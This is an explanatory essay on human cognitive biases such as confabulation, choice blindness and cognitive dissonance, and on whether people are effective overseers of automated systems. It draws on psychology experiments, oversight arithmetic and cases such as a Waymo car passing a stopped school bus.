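# Human cognitive biases and the oversight of powerful technology

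## What does it mean to say that people are poor overseers?

Human oversight means giving a person the task and the power to check, correct or stop decisions made by a machine or another person. Pilots oversee autopilots, radiologists oversee diagnostic software, and duty officers oversee missile-warning systems. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, policing and health care. Critics doubt that people are fit for the work, because people tend to justify their decisions after making them, reason towards what they would like to be true, and favour their own group. Psychologists have studied these tendencies for decades, and some trace them to human evolution. Defenders reply that people do catch machines' errors, and that the critics rarely show who or what would do the job better.

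A small case from Texas illustrates most of what it means to call people poor overseers. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty driverless Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. The car then sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped.

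The car had stopped correctly, and the human check overrode that. But Waymo's software also has a poor record with school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles in November 2026, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete. So removing the assistant might not make children safer. It is also unclear whether any bias produced the "No". The investigators had not determined a probable cause when they published. The assistant may have been hasty, had a poor view, or been misled by the several cars that had just driven past the bus.

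### What the terms mean

An overseer is a person or system with the task and the power to check, correct or stop another person's or system's decisions. Someone who just happens to notice a fault is not an overseer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. The assistant in Michigan clearly had the causal power, but may not have been able to see enough to know that the lights were on. Self-control is less of a moral notion than it sounds, since a dull job can be enough to undermine it. Sterz and colleagues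 imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard of accuracy or consistency. The word "systematic" separates it from random error. Suppose that a valve has a 10% chance of failing and that ten engineers estimate the chance. If their answers scatter widely but average 10%, they are making random errors. If the answers cluster around 6%, the engineers share a bias. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a paper on cancer radiotherapy that draws on the work of Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gives the standard formula, in which "noise" means unwanted scatter:

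mean squared error = bias² + noise²

With a bias of 4 percentage points and a scatter of 3, the mean squared error is 16 + 9 = 25. Averaging many independent estimates reduces the 9 but not the 16, so a second opinion helps with random error but does little about a bias that both reviewers share. Psychological biases can also produce scatter. If engineers who sold the valve estimate too low and engineers who would have to clean up after it estimate too high, each is biased, but the group's average may be about right.

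Critics rely mostly on three biases. One is rationalisation, in which a person acts or makes a choice and afterwards produces beliefs or reasons that would have made it sensible but did not cause it. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes this as rational action in reverse, as when a man shoots someone and concludes from having done so that the other person threatened his life. Cushman thinks the habit is useful on average. A radiologist who passes a scan with little scrutiny at the end of a long shift, and afterwards sincerely recalls that the image looked clean, may be rationalising.

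Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence partly according to the conclusion one wants. If the radiologist had persuaded the hospital to buy the software, she might see each of its errors as a borderline case. But Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that seems reasonable to them, and that they do not notice how their wishes influence their search for it.

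In-group bias is treating or judging members of one's own group more favourably than others. Our radiologist would show this bias if she ordered a second scan for patients of her own background but accepted the software's result for the rest.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"People are poor overseers" can mean that people have cognitive biases, that these biases damage oversight, or that some other arrangement would do better. Writers often treat each claim as if it followed from the one before, but a reader can accept one and reject the next.

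Whether people have these biases is a question for experimental psychology, and it is hard to answer. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes two obstacles. First, people very often already believe what they want to be true, so a person who dismisses an unwelcome study may be protecting a wish or may just be relying on prior beliefs. Second, many experiments lack a right answer. If a researcher asks people to rate the strength of a piece of evidence on a scale, no point on the scale is correct, and it's unclear what unbiased ratings would look like. Good evidence of bias therefore has to separate desire from prior belief and state what counts as a correct answer. It also has to replicate in other laboratories.

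Showing that the biases damage oversight requires evidence from oversight itself, because a bias found in students with nothing at stake may shrink in someone who will have to answer for the decision. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In some of these experiments, this expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information. Other biases, including hindsight bias (the feeling that one knew the outcome all along), persisted when people were urged to be accurate. Researchers therefore need to test each bias separately to find out whether a laboratory result carries over to oversight.

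The ideal test would give working overseers decisions with known right answers, count the errors they catch and the correct decisions they spoil, and show that a bias, rather than fatigue or a bad screen, explains their mistakes. Such a test is seldom possible in real institutions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that for many oversight decisions nobody can identify the true, unbiased outcome, and that a single decision is never enough to establish a bias. They are writing about automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names, which means relying on an automated system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong.

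Oversight can also fail when the overseer judges correctly. In October 2025 an AI gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County flagged a bag of crisps as a weapon. According to The Baltimore Banner, the school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. After a miscommunication among school officials, the principal passed the matter on anyway, and police handcuffed a student at gunpoint, as the newspaper AFRO reported. Less biased reviewers would not have prevented this, because the security staff had already made the right decision.

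The claim that another arrangement would do better should be tested by comparing the two on the same cases and by the same standard. The alternative might be no review, a second reviewer, a person from outside the organisation, or another AI system. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), concedes part of the critics' point, that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that an organisation usually buys a system because it expects it to outperform its human experts, then appoints those same experts to supervise it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by three researchers in the field, presents this as a puzzle about an imaginary hospital tool called DocBot, which diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, while the doctors diagnose 80% correctly. The puzzle is how often the doctors will be able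 to tell which of DocBot's answers are wrong.

The two percentages aren't enough to answer that question. A doctor who replaced every one of DocBot's diagnoses with her own would double the errors, from 10 in 100 to 20. But if she stepped in only when she was very sure, the two together might well make fewer errors than either would alone.

### Mistakes and misuse

The meaning also depends on whether the overseer is there to prevent mistakes or misuse. A mistake is an output that is wrong by the standards of the people who run the system, such as a missed haemorrhage on a scan. Misuse is harm that the people in charge intend or accept. For example, a government that uses an accurate face-recognition system to arrest peaceful protesters is misusing it, even though the software works as intended.

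The condition of fitting intentions in Sterz and colleagues' list separates misuse from mistakes. A commander who means to kill civilians is more dangerous if he has complete control of a weapon, excellent information and steady nerves. Better screens and training help with mistakes but do little against misuse. Preventing misuse depends on whether somebody who does not share the commander's aims has the power to refuse.

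Different biases affect the oversight of mistakes and misuse. Nearly everyone involved would be glad to catch a mistake, so the main dangers are inattention, automation bias and random error. Misuse gives more room to motivated reasoning and in-group bias, because the people giving the order want to reach a particular conclusion and the people harmed are often outsiders. In either case, rationalisation can follow once someone has signed off. The division isn't strict, since an executive who staked a career on a faulty product has a motive to explain its mistakes away.

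### The arithmetic of a check

For mistakes, at least, one can write down when a human check helps. Let *e* be the system's error rate. Let *c* be the overseer's catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* the false override rate, the share of the system's correct decisions that the overseer wrongly changes. (All three presuppose agreement on what counts as an error. By the lights of a government bent on misuse, an official who refuses an order is committing a false override.) Out of all decisions, the overseer repairs a share *c* × *e* and spoils a share *f* × (1 − *e*). Review lowers the number of errors only if

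*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors fixes 20 and leaves 30. If she also wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 28.5 errors, for a total of 58.5, which is more than the 50 there would be without review. If she wrongly overrides only 1%, she adds 9.5 errors, and the total falls to 39.5.

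The better the system, the less room the reviewer has. At a catch rate of 40%, these are the false override rates at which she breaks even:

| System error rate | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors she repairs | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.04% |

At a 1% error rate she repairs four decisions, so to do more good than harm she can spoil at most three of the 990 correct decisions. She did harm at a 5% error rate, but with the same biases she would do good at DocBot's 10%, where she would leave 87 errors instead of 100. Whether people are poor overseers can therefore depend on the quality of the system they oversee, which a bare statement that they are poor overseers leaves out.

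The catch rate and the false override rate also tend to rise and fall together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to explain this. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. (Response bias need not be a cognitive bias.) An overseer who becomes more suspicious without becoming more sensitive will catch more errors but also override more correct outputs. Only greater sensitivity improves one rate without worsening the other. So a person who rarely overrides a very reliable system may be judging well, and a low catch rate alone does not show automation bias.

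Oversight also depends on what the overseer believes about the system. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models when review is worthwhile. In its model, a reviewer who overrates whoever drafted the work checks less and lets more errors through. But reviewers have to check a lot of work before they can know that errors are rare enough to stop checking. By the paper's rule of thumb, showing that errors are rarer than some threshold takes about three divided by that threshold in audited cases, all free of errors, so a 1% threshold requires about 300 cases. In the paper's own test, an AI model drafted 140 briefs without a natural error, which supports a ceiling of only about 2.1% on the error rate.

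So far we have counted every error equally, but errors in dangerous technology can differ greatly in severity. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harms. The reviewer who left 58.5 errors had corrected 20 wrong decisions and introduced 28.5 new errors, so she reduces the total harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, about one and a half times as bad as those she introduces. For example, the hospital should keep her if one of the 20 was a fatal dose and the 28.5 were appointments delayed by a day.

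This helps only those overseers who catch the grave errors. Someone who catches the same 40% of errors, but only clerical slips, and misses the fatal dose is far less useful. False overrides also vary in how much harm they do. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's purpose may be more compatible with correcting too much than with correcting too little, but they add that overcorrection also harms the organisation using the system and the people whose cases it decides. When an overseer can only halt a machine, a wrong intervention often only wastes time. But the assistant in Michigan could also set a stopped car moving, with children boarding a bus in front of it.

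## Do people invent reasons for their choices after making them?

When an overseer misses an error, investigators usually start by asking her why. If a radiologist answers that the image looked clean, her hospital may buy better screens, which won't help if she passed the scan because she was tired. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons confabulation. It overlaps with rationalisation, but people can also rationalise without telling anyone their reasons.

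### Stockings, detergents and a disagreeable teacher

The modern debate began with Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which describes a mock consumer survey in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most, possibly because they looked along the row from the left and put off choosing until they had seen everything. In a similar survey, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favoured the right-hand end. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

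In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Learning "ocean-moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the learned pairs doubled how often students gave the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

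People also cited influences that had no effect. Most of those who watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, but their ratings were no lower than other viewers'.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked what caused a choice, they report what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind, rather than looking inward and finding the actual cause. The quality of stockings is a plausible reason for preferring them, unlike their place on a table. On this account, people are often right about why they chose something, but only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

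If the theory is right, a stranger with the same general knowledge should explain a person's judgement as well as the person can. In an experiment by Nisbett and a colleague, participants read a file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced them, while outsiders who had not read the file guessed how such details would influence someone. For judgements of her intelligence, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects (1 is perfect agreement in pattern, 0 is none), and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For judgements of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, participants' reports correlated −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about equally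 badly.

Each of these correlations rests on only five details and on averages across people. The stocking study also measures an effect across a group, so it can't show which shoppers were influenced by position. If 40 shoppers in 100 take the right-hand pair when chance alone would give 25, position accounts for about 15 of the 40 choices. The other 25 shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced them.

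Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, points out that the shoppers' failure to report a reason doesn't show that they had no access to it. The interviewers had asked an impossible question, which of four identical pairs of stockings was best, and Stafford thinks it could be rational to give an implausible answer and defend it. A philosophical paper, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing what influenced the comparison.

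I find these replies persuasive about the stockings, but they do less to explain another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, in which nobody was asked an impossible question. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. His looks and accent were essentially the same in both films, but most of those who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking the man had affected how they judged his accent. They said the reverse, that his accent had made them dislike him.

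### Patients with a divided brain

Writers often cite the split-brain patients studied by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga as a clear case of confabulation in individuals. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains, usually to treat severe epilepsy. *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*, a teaching summary of Gazzaniga's work, describes the best-known test. The experimenter showed a chicken claw to the patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right hemisphere. The patient then pointed to matching cards. The right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and the left hand chose a shovel to go with the snow.

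When the experimenter asked about the shovel, the patient answered at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Here the experimenter knew the real cause of the choice and that the speaking half of the patient's brain had never seen it. The patient didn't say "I don't know", although that would have been the accurate answer.

It's hard to generalise from this case to ordinary people. The operation had removed the normal route by which the snow scene could have reached speech, so the case shows how a person fills a gap in knowledge, but not how often healthy people have such gaps. Stafford makes the same objection to using split-brain patients and fictional amnesiacs as evidence that everyone rationalises all the time.

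### The swapped photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to observe individual healthy people giving reasons for a choice they had not made. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. On some trials, a second card showing the other face was hidden behind each photograph. The experimenter laid the photographs down and slid the card hidden behind her choice across the table, while his sleeve covered the original. He then asked her to pick up the card, which showed the face she had rejected, and explain her choice.

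Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. Some people had two seconds to look, others five, and others as long as they liked. Participants reported 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, immediately. Counting every sign of detection, including what people said in interviews afterwards, raised the figure to no more than 26%. People with unlimited time detected somewhat more swaps, but people did no better with dissimilar faces than with similar ones. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

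The researchers then compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with the reasons they gave for swapped ones. Three raters who did not know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some explanations of swapped choices must have been invented, because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Others clearly came from the original choice, as when someone praised the woman's smile although the woman in the swapped picture looked solemn.

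A follow-up study, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), analysed 391 explanations from another 80 people, one of whom said a swapped face had "a generous nose". Word counts and software that compares texts by meaning again showed very few differences.

The 2005 paper raises the radical possibility that, if invented reasons sound just like real ones, the real ones are invented too. I don't think the similarity supports this very well. A person who is holding a photograph and has to say why she likes it will mostly describe the photograph, whether or not she chose it. The two sets of explanations could therefore sound alike even if people's accounts of their real choices were accurate.

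The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket with jars that had a lid at each end and a different jam or tea in each half. By turning a jar over, the experimenter could give shoppers a second taste of the jam they had rejected. Shoppers objected at once to 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps. About a third of swaps counted as detected by the loosest standard, which included remarks that the sample tasted stronger or sweeter the second time. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers objected at once no more than a fifth of the time. Half the participants knew that they would take home whichever product they chose. They detected no more of the jam swaps than the other participants did, and fewer of the tea swaps (19.6% against 46.3%).

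The same Swedish group later tested opinions, which matter more to an overseer's work than preferences for jam. In a study published in 2012, they surveyed people's moral attitudes on paper and used a magic trick to reverse two of each person's answers. They found that 69% of participants failed to detect at least one of the two changes, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just written. In a similar study during a Swedish general election campaign, people detected no more than 22% of the altered answers on political issues.

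### Did people notice and say nothing?

All these figures rely on what people said, so they may miss people who noticed a swap and kept quiet. Hall and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt this. Nobody feels awkward about saying that a second spoonful tastes different, they argued, and participants often seemed astonished when they learned of the trick. People who accepted a swap were also as confident in their choice afterwards as people whose jam was never switched.

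Psychologists at Tübingen tested the objection more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). They moved the task to a computer and measured people's pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs in each of 30 trials. In eight trials, the computer then showed them the photograph they had not chosen for five seconds and asked them to explain their choice. Afterwards, the experimenters revealed the trick, gave people a sheet of all 30 pairs, and asked which ones the computer had swapped. The second experiment repeated this with 23 people and grey photographs of women's faces, which are closer to the original materials.

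With the colour photographs, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps during the task. On the sheet they picked out 84%, and wrongly picked fewer than one unswapped pair each, on average. The gap was larger for the first swap, which 10 of the 41 people mentioned at the time and 31 identified later. Ten people never mentioned any swap, but on average they identified between six and seven of their eight. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them.

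Those eight people were playing along, giving reasons for a choice they knew they had not made. An observer who counted only spoken objections would have wrongly recorded eight cases of confabulation, which requires sincere explanations.

In both experiments, people's pupils were also wider after a swap than after an honest display, whether or not they reported the swap. From this and the memory test, the Tübingen researchers infer that people often notice a swap without reporting it. They estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they didn't mention.

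| Study | What the experimenters swapped | Reported at once | Detected by any measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces on cards | 13% | at most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Jam | 14.4% | 33.3% |
| Hall and colleagues | Tea | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness* | Colour photographs on a screen | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness* | Grey faces on a screen | 59.8% | 71.7% |

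How far does this undo the earlier work? The two-thirds estimate pools two very different results. People later identified 83% of the colour swaps they had kept quiet about, but only 29% of the face swaps. The memory test is a poor instrument for faces, though. People later picked out only 53% of the face swaps that they had reported aloud and so had certainly noticed, and they wrongly picked about 9% of the unswapped pairs. One can make a rough correction for both faults. Let *p* be the share of unreported face swaps that people had in fact noticed, and assume that they remembered these as well as the ones they reported. Then

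0.53*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*) = 0.29

and *p* comes to a little under one half. The same sum for the colour photographs gives about 96%. So with faces, perhaps half of the apparent blindness was real. This rests on 68 unreported swaps, and people may also have worked out some swaps only when they saw the sheet, which would make even these estimates of noticing too high.

Pupil widening alone cannot show whether people were aware of a swap. Members of the Swedish group had earlier found the same widening on unreported swaps and interpreted it as mental effort without awareness. Swaps that people reported neither at the time nor later would be a decisive case. In the first Tübingen experiment, the widening on these swaps was not statistically significant, but it came from just 16 trials by 11 people. In the second experiment it was significant, which could mean that people noticed and then forgot,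 or that a pupil can respond to a mismatch the person never becomes aware of.

The procedure had also changed. It used eight swaps instead of three, which gave people more chance to become suspicious, and participants became more likely to report a swap as the trials went on. Several participants explained the wrong picture as a computer malfunction or their own wrong key press. Someone who has just watched an experimenter slide a card across a table can't explain it that way. The Tübingen researchers accept that people's reasons for staying silent may differ with cards, but they expect people to notice those mismatches too. They add that objecting to a card trick means accusing the experimenter to his face.

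Some philosophers suggest that the person's choice may also have really changed. A participant who slightly preferred one face looks properly at the other, finds that she likes it, and says why. Her reasons then accurately describe what she prefers now, and her only mistake is thinking that she preferred it all along. This fits some of what people said in Tübingen, such as one participant's remark that the two pictures looked similar but "this one" looked more vivid. It also fits the finding that people objected less often when they had been unsure of their choice. If an overseer's verdict changed in this way, she would be describing her current opinion accurately, but her hospital might still worry that it had changed so easily.

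### When the interviewer rules out the reasons

Moral psychologists have a similar dispute. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students said it was wrong. When they cited birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story excluded both. Many eventually admitted that they could not explain their verdict, but they kept it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as a sign that people reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

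Critics reply that the students had reasons and the interviewer dismissed them. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many people do not believe the story's assurance that nobody would be hurt. A person who thinks the siblings took a terrible risk still has a reason to condemn them after hearing that it turned out well, just as one can condemn a drunk driver who got home safely.

The objection matters when judging overseers. An operator might halt a chemical process because something seems off, then find that an engineer can answer every worry she puts into words. She may still have been responding to real evidence. How well she defends the decision doesn't show whether she had grounds for it.

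### Evidence that people know why they chose

Stafford's broader complaint is that the effects are small. Three of the experiments commonly cited for rationalisation measured how people's ratings moved after they had acted or chosen, and the average shifts were about 1%, 11% and 13% of the rating scale. If a reviewer must accept or reject a decision, a 1% shift would change the verdict only in the closest cases. Stafford argues that writers who speak of "gross errors" have not shown them, although an average can hide large shifts in a few people. The complaint doesn't apply to choice blindness, where a participant accepts the opposite of what she picked, so the argument there has to be about what her acceptance means.

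More recent work has directly measured how accurately people know what influenced their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights they estimated by fitting mathematical models to the choices.

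The weights people said they gave to each attribute had an average correlation with the weights fitted to their choices of 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. The correlation was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Many people had chosen on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate in describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

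Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of participants with outsiders. They showed each outsider all the choices that one participant had made, and paid for accurate answers. The participants, who were not paid for accuracy, still did better, with correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This contradicts the older finding that people know no more about their own choices than a stranger does. The results may differ partly because the older comparison averaged across people, which removes what a participant knows about herself that isn't true of everyone else. The participants' advantage does not prove that they introspected directly, since they might have remembered past choices or held theories about their own character that an outsider lacks.

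The results surprised specialists too. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

This does not refute the stocking study, because the two studies tested different things. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, then asked them about attributes listed in a table. They did not ask whether the left-hand home had an advantage. They also note that people may be less accurate about choices between other people, where they may have a motive not to know which social biases influence them.

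### Where self-reports fail, and how often

Self-reports are least trustworthy when the real influence is something people would not think of as a reason, such as an item's position on a table or the presence of other people. Nisbett and Wilson recount experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people became less likely to help someone in distress as the number of bystanders grew. Participants denied that the others had affected them, however the experimenters put the question. A reviewer who checks a file less carefully because two colleagues will also look at it might just as sincerely deny their influence. But if she says she approved a loan mainly because of the applicant's income, which was on the form in front of her, the findings on homes and films give some reason to believe her.

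People's explanations are also less reliable for choices that were weak or forgettable. The Tübingen paper cites a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85% of swaps, and another in which people caught nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. People seem to notice when a choice they care about has been changed. But much of an overseer's work consists of minor, similar decisions, such as how to handle one of hundreds of alerts in a shift, and inquiries tend to ask about them weeks later. Nisbett and Wilson thought delay was perhaps the main reason such reports become less accurate.

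Nobody knows how often people invent their reasons, because nobody has checked the explanations people give for a fair sample of everyday decisions. Nisbett and Wilson admit they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. Morris and colleagues picked a task in which the possible reasons were unusually plain. In the swap experiments, the share of swaps that people showed no sign of noticing ranged from about three quarters with cards to under a tenth with colour photographs. Even a person who misses a swap may describe her real choices accurately.

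In the studies of homes and films, some people described their own choices almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance. Questionnaires asking people how reflective or insightful they were did not predict who would be accurate, so a hospital could not identify the radiologists who describe their decisions most reliably by asking them how well they understand their own thinking.

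## Do people change their attitudes to fit what they have done?

A radiologist who misremembers why she approved a diagnostic tool may still judge it fairly a year later. The greater risk to her hospital is that approving the tool raised her opinion of it. The best-known reason to expect this is the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, when their actions and beliefs conflict, and this discomfort pushes them to change their beliefs. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a teaching chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, gives the example of Paul, who speaks passionately about animal welfare while eating a steak. Paul can't change what he has eaten, but he can come to believe that ethical farming does animals no real harm.

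Daryl Bem, another American psychologist, argued in 1967 that the discomfort isn't needed to explain the change in attitude. According to his self-perception theory, people often have only a vague inner sense of their attitudes, so they work them out from their behaviour, as an observer would. A man who wonders whether he likes brown bread may conclude that he does because he is always eating it.

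Both theories predict that people's attitudes will shift towards what they have done, especially when nothing else obviously explains the act. Festinger's theory also predicts that people will feel uncomfortable first, and that their attitudes will change less when they can blame the discomfort on something else. Bem's theory doesn't require discomfort, and it predicts that people who already have clear attitudes will change least, because they have little need to infer them from their actions.

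### One dollar for a lie

Festinger and James Carlsmith published the classic experiment in 1959. Students spent an hour on deliberately dull work, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenters then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the work was enjoyable. When an interviewer later asked how enjoyable it had been, on a scale from −5 to +5, the students who had lied for $1 averaged +1.35. Those who had lied for $20 averaged −0.05, and students who had told no lie averaged −0.45. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough excuse for lying, while those paid $1 could make sense of what they had said only by coming to believe it.

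Bem described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them to guess how much a student had liked the work. They guessed that a student paid $1 had liked it more, as the experiment had found. Someone who praises a task for $1 probably means it, and Bem thought the students had drawn the same conclusion about themselves.

An experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper in 1974 favoured Festinger's theory. They gave students an inert pill before asking them to write an essay against their own views. Those who believed the pill would make them tense did not change their attitudes, presumably because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Bem's theory does not obviously explain this, but the experiment had only ten students in each condition.

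By then researchers had mostly switched from varying the payment to varying participants' freedom to refuse. Someone who acts under orders can blame the orders, so only people who feel free should need to change their beliefs. Psychologists call this procedure induced compliance, and for decades many of them treated free choice as necessary for dissonance to change an attitude.

### Thirty-nine laboratories

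Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They published their analysis plan before collecting data. In most laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and, already having enough arguments against it, now wanted arguments in favour. The experimenter told some students to start writing. She reminded others that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. A third group, equally free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. All but two of the laboratories had asked students for their opinion at least a week earlier.

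| Average | Free to refuse, argued for the policy | Told to argue for the policy | Free to refuse, neutral topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy beforehand (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Change in support after writing | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

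Freedom to refuse made almost no difference to how much students changed their minds. The gap between the first two groups was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11), so freedom is unlikely to have added more than about a fifth of a point on the nine-point scale. The replication was based on a 1983 experiment with ten students per condition, which reported a gap of 2.40 standard deviations.

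Arguing for the policy did change attitudes. Students who argued for it, having been free to refuse, moved about half a point (0.31 standard deviations) further towards supporting it than those who wrote on a neutral topic. They still averaged only 2.60 out of 9, so the typical student remained firmly opposed to higher fees. The neutral group also became slightly more favourable, perhaps because many students had started at the bottom of the scale and could only move up.

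In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers, one of the lead researchers, said that the essay's effect "tends to support the core hypothesis" of cognitive dissonance theory. The reports of discomfort and conflict fit Festinger's account better than Bem's. But people can also persuade themselves without discomfort. A student who spends five minutes looking for reasons to raise fees may find some good ones. If discomfort had driven the change, the students who felt worst should have changed their attitudes most, but those who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the policy. This isn't decisive, because the students most opposed to higher fees would probably both dislike writing the essay more and be harder to persuade.

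### Was anyone really unfree?

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students in the "told" group rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale. If they felt fairly free, dissonance theory would predict their attitudes to change too. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that among students who had argued for the policy, those who felt freer had become more favourable to it. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (QOSHE, 2026), a reposted column, the Harmon-Joneses add that only one of the two experiments in the 1983 paper found the predicted attitude change, which made the paper an odd choice to replicate. They also cite thousands of other dissonance experiments, and a study in which a version of ChatGPT shifted its stated attitudes more when given a choice.

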